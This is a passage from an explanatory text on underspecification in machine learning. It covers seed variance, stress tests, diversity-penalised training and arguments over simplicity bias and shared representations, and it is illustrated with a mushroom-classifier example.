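| The decision | Eat or discard each mushroom; no third option such as asking an expert |
| The costs | About 1,000 for eating a poisonous one, 5 for discarding an edible one |
| The meaning of the label | "Poisonous" includes species that cause illness only when eaten with alcohol |
| The cases | Wild mushrooms from two forests in autumn, including kinds that the records lack |
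| What is known at the time | A photograph taken in the field, with no laboratory result |
| What should not change the answer | Lighting, camera, the angle of the photograph |
| What should change it, however small | A ring on the stem, the colour of the gills |
| Who might tamper | Nobody |

The estimates of how bad each error is can be rough. The eater's decisions stay the same as long as poisoning is between 49 and 999 times as bad as wasting a good mushroom, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three does no harm here. The line about what is known at the time would have shown that the surgical ink in the skin-cancer photographs comes too late to be a useful clue. The two lines about changes keep a developer from choosing augmentations out of habit. Random recolouring would be a poor choice for this eater, who needs the colour of the gills.

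The line about cases is the hardest to fill in, since people rarely know every case a model will be used on. A partial answer is still useful. Writing "two forests" shows the developer that they need to find out how many of the trait-free mushrooms in the second forest are poisonous before anyone eats them.

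## Test whether the data leave several rules open

A written statement of use, such as the mushroom eater's, lists behaviours that a developer can test for in a trained model. The same tests can show whether the training data determined each behaviour or left it to chance. The procedure, which follows D'Amour and colleagues, has four steps.

1. Write down the behaviour that the use requires.
2. Build tests on inputs where a rule with that behaviour and a rule without it give different answers.
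3. Train the model several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed.
4. Compare how much the runs differ on held-out data with how much they differ on the tests.

### Requirements that a test can refute

D'Amour and colleagues use the word "contract" for a required behaviour stated explicitly enough that a test could show the statement to be false. "The model copes with bad light" is too vague to test, so a contract might say instead that the model gives the same answer for the same mushroom in sun and in shade. The ordinary held-out test checks only one contract, that the model performs well on average on future cases from the training distribution.

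A stress test is an evaluation on inputs that the developer picks to make candidate rules disagree. For the red squares and blue circles, a handful of red circles would do. D'Amour and colleagues use these types:

| Stress test | What the developer does | Example for the mushroom eater | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Splits the test set by some feature and scores each part separately | Mushrooms with and without a ring on the stem | Cannot cover kinds of case that the test set lacks |
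| Shifted | Scores the model on cases from a changed source | Photographs from the second forest | Gives an average, which does not show which change did the harm |
| Contrastive | Changes one thing about an input and compares the outputs | The same mushroom in sun and in shade | The edit may change something else as well |

A contrastive test needs no labels if it only requires the answer to stay the same. The eater can take two pictures of an unidentified mushroom and check that the model gives the same answer for both. A model that calls everything edible would also pass, so the developer needs pairs for which the answer must change as well.

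### Retraining with a different seed

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Developers don't choose a seed for its effect on red circles, so if the model's answer for red circles depends on the seed, neither the data nor the developer's deliberate choices determined that answer.

The logistic regression from the red squares example shows how this happens. Both features are again coded as +1 and −1, but each weight now starts at a small random number instead of zero. Colour and shape have the same value in every training example, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A red circle's score is this difference, the colour weight minus the shape weight. About half the seeds therefore produce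 the rule "red" and half produce "square". All of these models score 100% on held-out items, but if the wanted rule is "red", each scores either 0% or 100% on red circles.

Real results are rarely so clear, and some spread between runs is noise. Suppose every run has a 70% chance of getting each of 200 stress cases right, independently of the other cases. The runs are equally good, but their scores will have a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, and the best and worst of 20 runs will typically be about 12 points apart.

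*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) measured how much this matters for BERT, Google's 2018 language model. It fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset) a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The smaller version's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 points would have remained on an unlimited test set. For the larger version the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its spread came from real differences between the trained models.

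D'Amour and colleagues therefore check not only the size of the spread but also whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test score. A strong link would mean that some runs are better trained and that the developer could identify them without a stress test. They also check whether the runs differ by more than random errors would explain.

### Spread and uniform drop

Suppose 20 runs all score about 95% on held-out data, but their scores on a large stress test range from 40% to 90%. The best run learned a rule that has most of the required behaviour and fits the training distribution as well as the others do. Since the other runs learned different rules, the training data allowed this rule without requiring it, and the procedure is underspecified.

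If all 20 runs score between 40% and 42%, the seed made almost no difference, and the cause must be something the runs have in common. Often this is a training set on which the wrong rule scores best. With the camera that misreads one shape in ten, for example, a learner that minimises errors will choose "red" whatever the seed. D'Amour and colleagues use the spread of scores across seeds to tell underspecification from what they call structural failure.

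A uniform drop is harder to interpret than a spread, because it has other possible causes. The stress inputs may be too degraded for any rule to work, or all the runs may have chosen the same rule from several that fit the data equally well. To tell which, a developer can force the model to behave as required and measure its held-out accuracy again. Forcing "square" on the data from the bad camera lowers accuracy by ten points, but it would not lower accuracy if the rules fit equally well. D'Amour and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test on a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The model partly relied on the time of day, which reflects staff routines as well as the patient's condition. A version trained without the time did equally well on held-out records, so the data had not required the model to use it.

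### Image classifiers and pronouns

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier first trained on about 300 million images. For a shifted stress test, they added severe artificial damage to the ordinary test photographs. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

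| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

On pixelated images, accuracy varied more than 20 times as much between ResNet-50 runs as it did on undamaged images, and accuracy on undamaged images did not predict which runs would do well. The larger model and its extra data raised every average, but the runs still varied. Pixelation also lowered accuracy in all the ResNet-50 runs, by an average of 56 points. This drop was far larger than the differences between runs, so choosing the best seed would have recovered only a small part of it.

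Another of their experiments used a contrastive test. They trained five copies of the larger BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. Each test sentence identified one person by profession, mentioned a second person, and gave enough clues to show which of them the pronoun referred to. The researchers changed the pronoun's gender and measured how far the model's answer moved towards or away from the person identified by profession. They then correlated these shifts with the share of women working in each profession.

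A model that ignored gender stereotypes would have a correlation near zero. The 100 models had correlations from 0.26 to 0.51, a slightly wider range than earlier researchers had found across different types of model (0.31 to 0.55). Held-out accuracy barely predicted a model's correlation. Models from the same pretraining run, the long initial training on general text, tended to have similar correlations. A developer who varied only the fine-tuning seed would have missed the differences between pretraining runs.

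### A hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known experiment of this kind, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned one released version of BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentence pairs.

In MNLI, a second sentence made of the same words as the first usually follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. The stress test contained pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object in this way, the models scored between 0% and 66%, with an average of 19%. Most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

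The models seem to have learned different rules rather than better or worse versions of the same one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis that grouped the same 100 models by whether a path of low error connects their weights. This produced almost the same two groups as sorting the models by whether they handled shared words correctly.

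### Newer and larger models

BERT is small by current standards, and some later work suggests that larger language models depend less on the seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes and concludes that language modelling is largely stable, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models with different seeds give to the next word. The larger models diverged and then came to agree again late in training, but the smaller ones never returned to agreement. Models agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

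*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics problems, using three seeds. The model's score on a programming benchmark rose from 37.5 to 48.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. The gains were generally larger than the variation between seeds, which is good evidence that they are not due to chance. But the benchmarks measure general ability and were not designed to separate candidate rules. BERT's results on MNLI's own held-out pairs looked similarly stable.

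Large spreads have reappeared where researchers used inputs that differ more from the training data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used audiobook recordings to train a speech-recognition model that contains a two-billion-parameter language model. Across six seeds, the share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. The run with the fewest errors on audiobooks had the most on Common Voice. With an eight-billion-parameter language model and three seeds, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

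In stratified tests by Ginjala and colleagues, the error rate for Black speakers, whom the system served worst, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual error bar for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. When they nearly quadrupled the number of recordings in a test of accents, that test's error bar became nine times narrower but the spread between seeds hardly changed, so the spread was not noise from a small test. Doubling the training data and including harder recordings reduced the influence of the seed on most measures, while making three passes through the original data instead of one did not.

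The largest spread may arise before fine-tuning begins. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pretrained 278 models that differed only in their seeds. Their final losses were all within 5% of one another, but after identical fine-tuning, their accuracy on a test of generalisation varied by a factor of 7.2. Only 15 models generalised well. Two of these were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss, about as many as expected by chance. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each, most performed about the same with every seed. Changing only the fine-tuning seed of a released model could therefore give consistent results that mostly reflect its pretraining seed.

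Reporting only an average can hide differences between training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition and tested them on longer sums. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums and one that did not. The average matched neither cluster, so a developer should plot every run.

### When all the runs make the same mistake

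A new seed changes a few random choices but not the architecture, the coding of the inputs or the rest of the training procedure, so the runs share most of their inductive bias. If the programmer codes shape as +2 and −2 in the logistic regression, shape outweighs colour and, with small starting weights, every seed produces "square". The 20 models then agree even though the data fit "red" just as well, and all of them are wrong for the customer who sorts by paint.

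In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the models disagreed about swapped subjects and objects, but almost all of them failed on passives. They predicted that "the senators were helped by the managers" implies that the senators helped the managers. The best of the 100 models got 4% of these right. All 100 models also disagreed with the recorded label on 526 of the 9,815 sentence pairs in the ordinary held-out data. Some of those labels are doubtful, so unanimous disagreement can also point to an error in the data.

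Newer models show the same pattern. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry built on a seven-billion-parameter model, compares nine runs across three seeds and three training set sizes. All nine missed the same 18 test items.

D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that varying the seed alone underestimates the problem, and list other choices that people make for convenience, including the learning rate, the optimisation method and how the data are represented. Varying these as well is a better test. In the example, it would expose the coding of shape. It would still miss any preference that all the variants share, such as one for whichever feature is easiest to learn.

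### Forcing models to use different features

A stronger test looks for other rules deliberately instead of waiting for chance to produce them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models together and penalise them for relying on the same features. They measure reliance with the input gradient $\nabla f(x)$, which lists how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For two models, the penalty on an input is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

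$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}=\cos^2(\nabla f_1,\nabla f_2)=\frac{(\nabla f_1\cdot\nabla f_2)^2}{(\nabla f_1\cdot\nabla f_1)\,(\nabla f_2\cdot\nabla f_2)}$$

The penalty is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the logistic regression, the gradient of the score is the pair of weights for colour and shape. Two models that both have weights (1, 1) therefore have a penalty of 1. Two models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a penalty of 0, and both fit all thousand examples. Training with the penalty therefore favours learning "red" and "square" as separate models.

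In a photograph, models could escape this penalty by each relying on a different isolated pixel. Teney and colleagues therefore add another penalty for sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images. They learn from unlabelled images which changes do occur, and penalise the distance between a model's gradient and the nearest direction of that kind. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_{\text{indep}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}+\lambda_{\text{manifold}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}}$$

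where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary loss for wrong predictions, and the two λs set the strength of the penalties.

They first tried the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each picture alone was enough to predict the label. Each of four test sets kept one picture informative and randomised the other three. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each test set, averaged over the four.

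| Training method | Models trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 8 | 62.5% |
| penalty for shared features | 8 | 63.0% |
| penalty for shared features | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| both penalties | 8 | 76.2% |
| both penalties, then fine-tuning and combining models | 8 | 85.4% |
| training on labelled images like those in each test | | 85.5% |

The ordinarily trained models all relied on the handwritten digit. They were almost perfect when it was informative and no better than chance otherwise, so their agreement came from a shared bias. The 85.4% result shows that the same training labels could also support rules based on the other three pictures. However, the unlabelled images included the test collages, which contain combinations that never occur in training. This is like letting the developer of the red squares model see red circles without their labels. A developer without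 such images will have a weaker test.

Teney and colleagues then tested models on recognising tumours in microscope images of tissue from hospitals that were not in the training set. They kept the internal features of an existing network fixed and retrained only the final classifier. With ordinary training, different seeds gave almost identical results (68.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.1), so the usual retraining test would not have revealed a problem. With the penalties and the later refinements, the best of 12 classifiers averaged 82.5% using the same fixed features.

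Those figures rely on choosing the best model with labels from the new hospitals. Teney and colleagues found that 1% of that labelled data, fewer than 1,000 images, ranked the models almost exactly as the full set did. Without any such labels, the method can show that several rules fit but not which of them is right. It can also miss some rules. "Red and square" and "red or square" depend on the same two features and can have parallel gradients, so a penalty on shared features will not look for that pair. (DivDis, another method from 2022, trains models to disagree directly on unlabelled inputs.)

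### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer trains 20 models with different seeds and all of them behave the same way on a stress test. If each run has a probability *p* of behaving differently, all 20 agree with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds

$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.139$$

At 95% confidence, the chance that the next run differs could still be as high as about 14%. The same calculation gives these limits for other numbers of runs.

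| Runs that all agree | Highest chance, at 95% confidence, that a new run differs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Running three seeds, as is common in work on large language models, can reveal a large spread but cannot rule one out. The limits also apply only to further runs of the same procedure. With shape coded as +2 and −2, all 299 runs would produce "square", and the developer could rightly expect the same from the next run. But the customer who sorts by paint could not learn from these runs whether "square" is the rule they need.

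The other runs matter even to a developer who will deploy only one model, unless the stress tests cover everything that the use requires. With tests that complete, the developer could train 20 models and deploy one that passes. But few sets of tests are so complete, and a run that does well on one test may do badly on another. When D'Amour and colleagues put 100 language models through a dozen stress tests, the scores on different tests were mostly only weakly correlated. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) likewise found no seed that was consistently best across a range of language tasks. A wide spread between runs on the tested behaviours is therefore a reason to doubt the chosen model's untested behaviours.

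A stronger objection is that few developers can afford to pretrain a large model even twice. They can still vary the fine-tuning, but because all the runs start from the same pretrained model, they won't show how results vary with pretraining. Developers can also copy the tissue experiment and train a dozen deliberately different classifiers on a fixed network, which takes far less computation than retraining the network.

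## Judge whether the learner's own bias can be trusted

A developer who finds that several rules fit the data might do nothing and hope that the learner's inductive bias favours the right one. This hope has some basis, because although the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that does well on every conceivable task, large networks do well on many of the tasks people actually set them. Those tasks may share a property that networks are biased towards. The most popular candidate is simplicity, and the main worry about relying on it is that the simplest rule is often a shortcut.

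### Real labels are easy to compress

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) makes this case using compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that prints them. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of the strings of a given length can be printed by a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string, so a random string can be compressed by 20 bits or more at most about once in 500,000 tries.

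Real labels can be compressed much further. Any model that gives probabilities to labels can compress them, because a label given probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, half of them 0 and half 1, which take 100,000 bits to write out. A model that always gives the correct label a probability of 90% reduces this to about 15,200 bits. If the model takes 30,000 bits to store, the total is 45,200 bits, and random labels would almost never compress that much. Goldblum and colleagues did this calculation for networks trained on tables of data and on small photographs, and compressed most of the label sets well below their original length. Wolpert's theorem averages over all possible labellings equally, and nearly all of those are incompressible, so it describes tasks very unlike real ones.

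Networks also seem to favour simple patterns outside the domain they were built for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on topics such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a convolutional network on the images. The network predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, unlike those in the images convolutional networks are designed for.

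They also generated number sequences from formulas such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave a sequence exponentially lower probability as the shortest formula for it grew longer. Even GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than coin flips would, so part of this bias towards simplicity exists before training.

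A bias towards short rules is useful because of the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$E_{\text{new}}-E_{\text{train}}\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+b\ln 2}{2n}}$$

Here $E_{\text{train}}$ is a rule's error rate on *n* training examples, $E_{\text{new}}$ is its error rate on new cases from the same source, and *b* is the length in bits of the shortest self-contained program for the rule. A rule that does well in training will do well on new cases from that source, provided its program is short compared with the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, the square root is about 0.06 for a 100-bit rule and 0.59 for a 10,000-bit rule. The longer rule needs a million examples for the same guarantee as the shorter one.

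This bound allows the family to contain every program, as long as the learner prefers short ones, whereas the bound for finite families requires the developer to choose a small family in advance. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity could replace many specialised ones. In a small demonstration, they fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the power of *x*. It performed about as well as, or better than, a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce and an unpenalised high-degree one when data were plentiful.

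All this is good evidence that a sensible learner will do well on new cases from the training distribution, but it does not help with the red circles. "Red" and "square" have programs of about the same length, so the bound gives them the same guarantee, which covers only cases from the source that supplied the thousand examples. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a task that a learner cannot learn from unusual test cases on which a trained model fails, and their argument concerns the first.

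The same limit applies when a computer chooses the learner. By one calculation, if you use 20,000 held-out cases to pick the best of 100 million models, there is a more than 99% chance that the winner's error on those cases is within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. But if the held-out cases contain no red circles, the models' errors on them can't show which models handle red circles correctly.

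### Predicting with every program at once

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that real data are simple, but ask what the data are simple relative to. They also point out that Goldblum and colleagues rely on past success, which cannot justify a bias on its own, because the no-free-lunch argument applies to whole tasks as well as to single inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore defend short programs by comparing them with the alternatives people could actually use.

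Their starting point is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts with every possible program at once. Program *i* gives the data *x* a probability $\nu_i(x)$, and has a weight $w_i$ that halves with each extra bit of its length. The combined prediction is the weighted sum

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

This sum can never be smaller than any one of its terms. If *L* is the total log loss, meaning the number of bits needed to store the data using a predictor's probabilities, it follows that

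$$L(\xi,x)-L(\nu_i,x)\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

A program with a 50-bit description has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the mixture's total loss is at most 50 bits more than that program's, however much data there is. No computer can run this method exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce more output, but the method is a standard for judging those that computers can run.

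Ebtekar and colleagues let every program consult a store of background information, such as installed software and a copy of the web, which they call the predictor's information vantage point. *Hamlet* is a long text, but the command that downloads it is short, so the play counts as simple for a computer with internet access. They prove that, apart from a fixed constant, a rival program can beat their predictor only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. A program that happened to contain next year's share prices would do better, but nobody could write it on purpose. The theorem shows that no method we could realistically obtain would predict much better than theirs, though it doesn't guarantee that short programs will predict well.

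This is a stronger defence than an appeal to past success, but it assumes that the learner sees the right answer after each prediction. Suppose "red" takes 10 bits to describe and "square" takes 12, so that "red" starts with four times the weight. Both rules fit the thousand training examples, so the ratio does not change. If these are the only two rules, the mixture gives a red circle an 80% chance of having the label 1. If the wanted rule is "square", the mistake on the first red circle adds about 2.3 bits of loss, and it does not recur once someone reports the correct answer. Without that feedback, the model may put ten thousand red circles in the wrong bin.

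The theorem also shows that the developer of the red squares model could use extra information to outperform the learner. An example is knowing that the customer sorts by mould, if this is not in the data or anywhere else the learner can consult.

### Do capable learners find the same concepts?

Perhaps capable learners find the categories that people use, and not just any short rule. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out a version of this idea in 2021 as the natural abstraction hypothesis. It begins with a claim about physics: most details of a system make no difference to anything far away from it. Someone who wants to predict what a box of gas will do to its surroundings needs its temperature, volume and amount of gas, but not the position of every molecule. If *X* is the full state of the system, *F*(*X*) a short summary and *Y* something distant, then

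$$P(Y\mid X)\approx P(Y\mid F(X))$$

Wentworth hypothesises that everyday human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. If he is right, a model would have a concept of a tree much like ours without anyone defining it.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a related idea, that as neural networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network sees only pictures and another only text. A representation is the list of numbers into which a network turns an input, like the encoder descriptions in contrastive learning. They suggest three causes: each new task rules out some representations, larger networks are better able to find the best one, and a bias towards simplicity steers networks away from needlessly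 complicated ones.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every way of observing an event, whether by camera or in words, preserves all the information about it. Certain contrastive learners then assign the same similarity to two events *a* and *b*, up to a constant, whichever kind of observation they learn from. It is the logarithm of how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance:

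$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so Huh and colleagues also measured similarity in trained networks. They ran 1,024 Wikipedia pictures through a vision model and the pictures' captions through a language model. They then found each picture's ten nearest neighbours among the pictures and each caption's ten nearest neighbours among the captions. The score is the average share of neighbours that a picture and its caption have in common. Language models that predicted text better scored higher with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled one another more closely. But the highest score between vision and language was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap from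 a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

Later work suggests that much of the similarity between networks is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures rise with network size even when two representations are unrelated. Longer lists of numbers match better by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that pictures and captions no longer belonged together, and counted only similarity above the level in the shuffled data. The correlation between a model's language ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are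 close together, but not on the distances between them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may simply be the only other car. Among millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make for a language model. As the collection grew to 15 million items, the score for agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language held steady when the comparison used the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, which suggests that the two share little beyond broad categories.

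Researchers still disagree about the trend. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models had become better at reasoning benchmarks without becoming more similar to a vision model. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend does continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, though agreement remains well below that between models of the same kind. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports the sceptics on the stricter question of whether distances match, because convergence weakened as the measure required closer agreement. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that part of the mismatch comes from the data and will not disappear with scale. They also used the mismatch to induce a predictable failure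 to generalise in vision-language models.

The car example has the same ambiguity as the red circle, but in real data. Grouping cars by pose and grouping them by make are both sensible for some uses. A representation that serves many tasks has to record both, and the final classifier must still use one. Teney and colleagues' tissue classifiers all used the same fixed features and still differed widely in accuracy on new hospitals. With shared concepts, correcting a wrong choice would take fewer examples, since a learner that already has the concept "square" may need only one or two red circles to select it.

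### The simplest rule can be the shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) makes a case against relying on simplicity. Harshay Shah and colleagues built datasets in which an easy feature and a harder one both predicted the label. Some of their images had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. The trained networks did very well on held-out images of the same kind. Accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers randomised the digits but barely changed when they randomised the vehicles, so the networks had learned nothing useful about the vehicles. In other artificial datasets, networks relied on the simpler feature even when the complex one predicted the label better.

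Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected many such failures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A classifier recognised cows on grass but missed cows on a beach, and a pneumonia detector relied on marks that showed which hospital had taken the X-ray. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from memorised examples because a shortcut still works on the ordinary held-out test.

Compression helps explain when a learner will choose the shortcut. Suppose a 100-bit rule recognises cows by grass and is wrong on 5% of the training photographs, while a 5,000-bit rule recognises them by shape and is never wrong. Recording which answers the grass rule gets wrong takes about 0.29 bits per photograph. For n photographs, the total length is therefore about 100 + 0.29n bits with the grass rule and 5,000 bits with the shape rule.

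| Training photographs | Grass rule plus its errors | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 390 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 10,000 | about 3,000 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 100,000 | about 28,700 bits | 5,000 bits |

A learner that minimises description length switches from relying on grass to relying on shape at about 17,000 photographs. In a more varied collection, where grass gives the wrong label 20% of the time, it switches at about 6,800. If grass never gives the wrong label in training, the learner never switches. Real networks do not minimise description length exactly, and Shah and colleagues' results show that they can keep relying on a simple feature for longer than this calculation implies.

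Larger and more varied training sets seem to have reduced networks' habit of recognising objects by texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one with that shape about 96% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so about 22% of the time. In 2023, Google researchers reported 87% for a vision model with 22 billion parameters, trained on about four billion images. This fits the calculation above, since a larger collection contains more cases in which texture misleads, but the model's size and design had also changed, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. Whether shape is the right answer also depends on the task, since someone sorting fabrics would want the texture.

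Scale has not removed the general problem. Goldblum and colleagues, who are optimistic about simplicity, cite work in which transformers, the architecture behind current language models, learned shortcuts for recursive problems and then generalised poorly. Huh and colleagues suspect that simplicity bias grows stronger as models get bigger. If so, a larger model will be more reliable where the wanted rule is the simplest one that fits the data, and less reliable where a shortcut is simpler. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks, and accept that a shortcut may be more efficient for a narrow purpose.

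### Simple in which language?

The lengths in these examples depend on the language used to describe the rules. Scorzato recalls an extreme version of this objection, in which someone defines a new symbol Ξ to stand for all the equations of a theory, however complicated, and writes the theory as "Ξ = 0". In a language that contains Ξ, this is as short as a theory can be.

The red squares show how much can depend on vocabulary. A speaker who has the grue-like word "matches" but no word for shape must build "square" out of other words. Suppose a rule takes 10 bits when the language has a word for it and 30 bits when the speaker has to construct it. If each extra bit halves a rule's weight, the preference between the rules is as follows:

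| The language has words for | Length of "red" | Length of "square" | Weight of "red" relative to "square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour and shape | 10 bits | 10 bits | equal |
| colour and matching | 10 bits | 30 bits | about a million times greater |
| shape and matching | 30 bits | 10 bits | about a million times smaller |

The standard reply is that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. If *U* and *V* are both universal languages, meaning that either can express any program, then someone can write an interpreter for *V* in *U*. Any program in *V* will then run in *U* with the interpreter in front of it, so for all data *x*

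$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c_{UV}$$

where $c_{UV}$ is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on *x*. For a long enough sequence the constant becomes negligible beside the total length.

But the developer needs to compare the constant with the evidence that separates the rules, which can be far smaller than the dataset. Suppose "square" is right and one label in ten is wrong. Each red circle carries about 2.5 bits of evidence for "square" on average, so eight would typically make up for the 20-bit disadvantage in the second row of the table. If the disadvantage were 10,000 bits, about the length of a small program, it would take about 3,900 red circles. Even a million red squares would contribute nothing, because the rules agree on them. The constant is therefore too large to ignore whenever it exceeds the evidence from cases on which the rules disagree, which means that even one bit matters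 if the data contain no such cases.

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the constants become large when the competitor is a specialised method that exploits background knowledge. They also cite a result that choosing a suitable language can make a universal mixture's predictions follow any pattern on sequences up to a given length. They respond by including every language we know in the vantage point, so that specifying an interpreter takes only enough bits to say where it is stored. This is a good answer to contrived languages like the one with Ξ, but it leaves "red" and "square" in the first row of the table, where neither has an advantage.

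Scorzato restricts which quantities a theory may treat as directly measurable. He requires each direct measurement to give a central value and one unbroken range of error around it. If someone first sees a green emerald close to *t*₀ and the clock is slightly uncertain, the measurement of its colour has one range of error in terms of green and blue, but two separate ranges in terms of grue and bleen. Grue therefore fails the requirement. Colour and shape both meet it, since a camera can measure either, so the requirement gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

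### When to rely on the default

These arguments support relying on the learner's bias when new cases will come from the same source as the training data, or when the intended rule is clearly the simplest one that fits the data. Otherwise, the developer needs direct evidence from cases where the candidate rules disagree.

One way to judge the learner's bias is to list the simplest rules that would reproduce the training labels, including unwanted ones such as "there is grass in the picture" or "the X-ray came from the first hospital". For each rule, the developer collects real deployment cases in which it gives the wrong answer, labels them by hand and tests the model on them. As with retraining runs, if the model gets 59 out of 59 right, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on that kind of case is below 5%. If it gets 299 out of 299 right, the developer can be equally confident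 that the rate is below 1%.

How many are enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. The mushroom eater, whose threshold is about a 0.5% chance of poison, would need an expert to check about 600 mushrooms that the model called edible in the second forest and find them all harmless. Someone sorting holiday photographs could accept far weaker evidence, because mistakes do little harm and the owner will notice and correct them.

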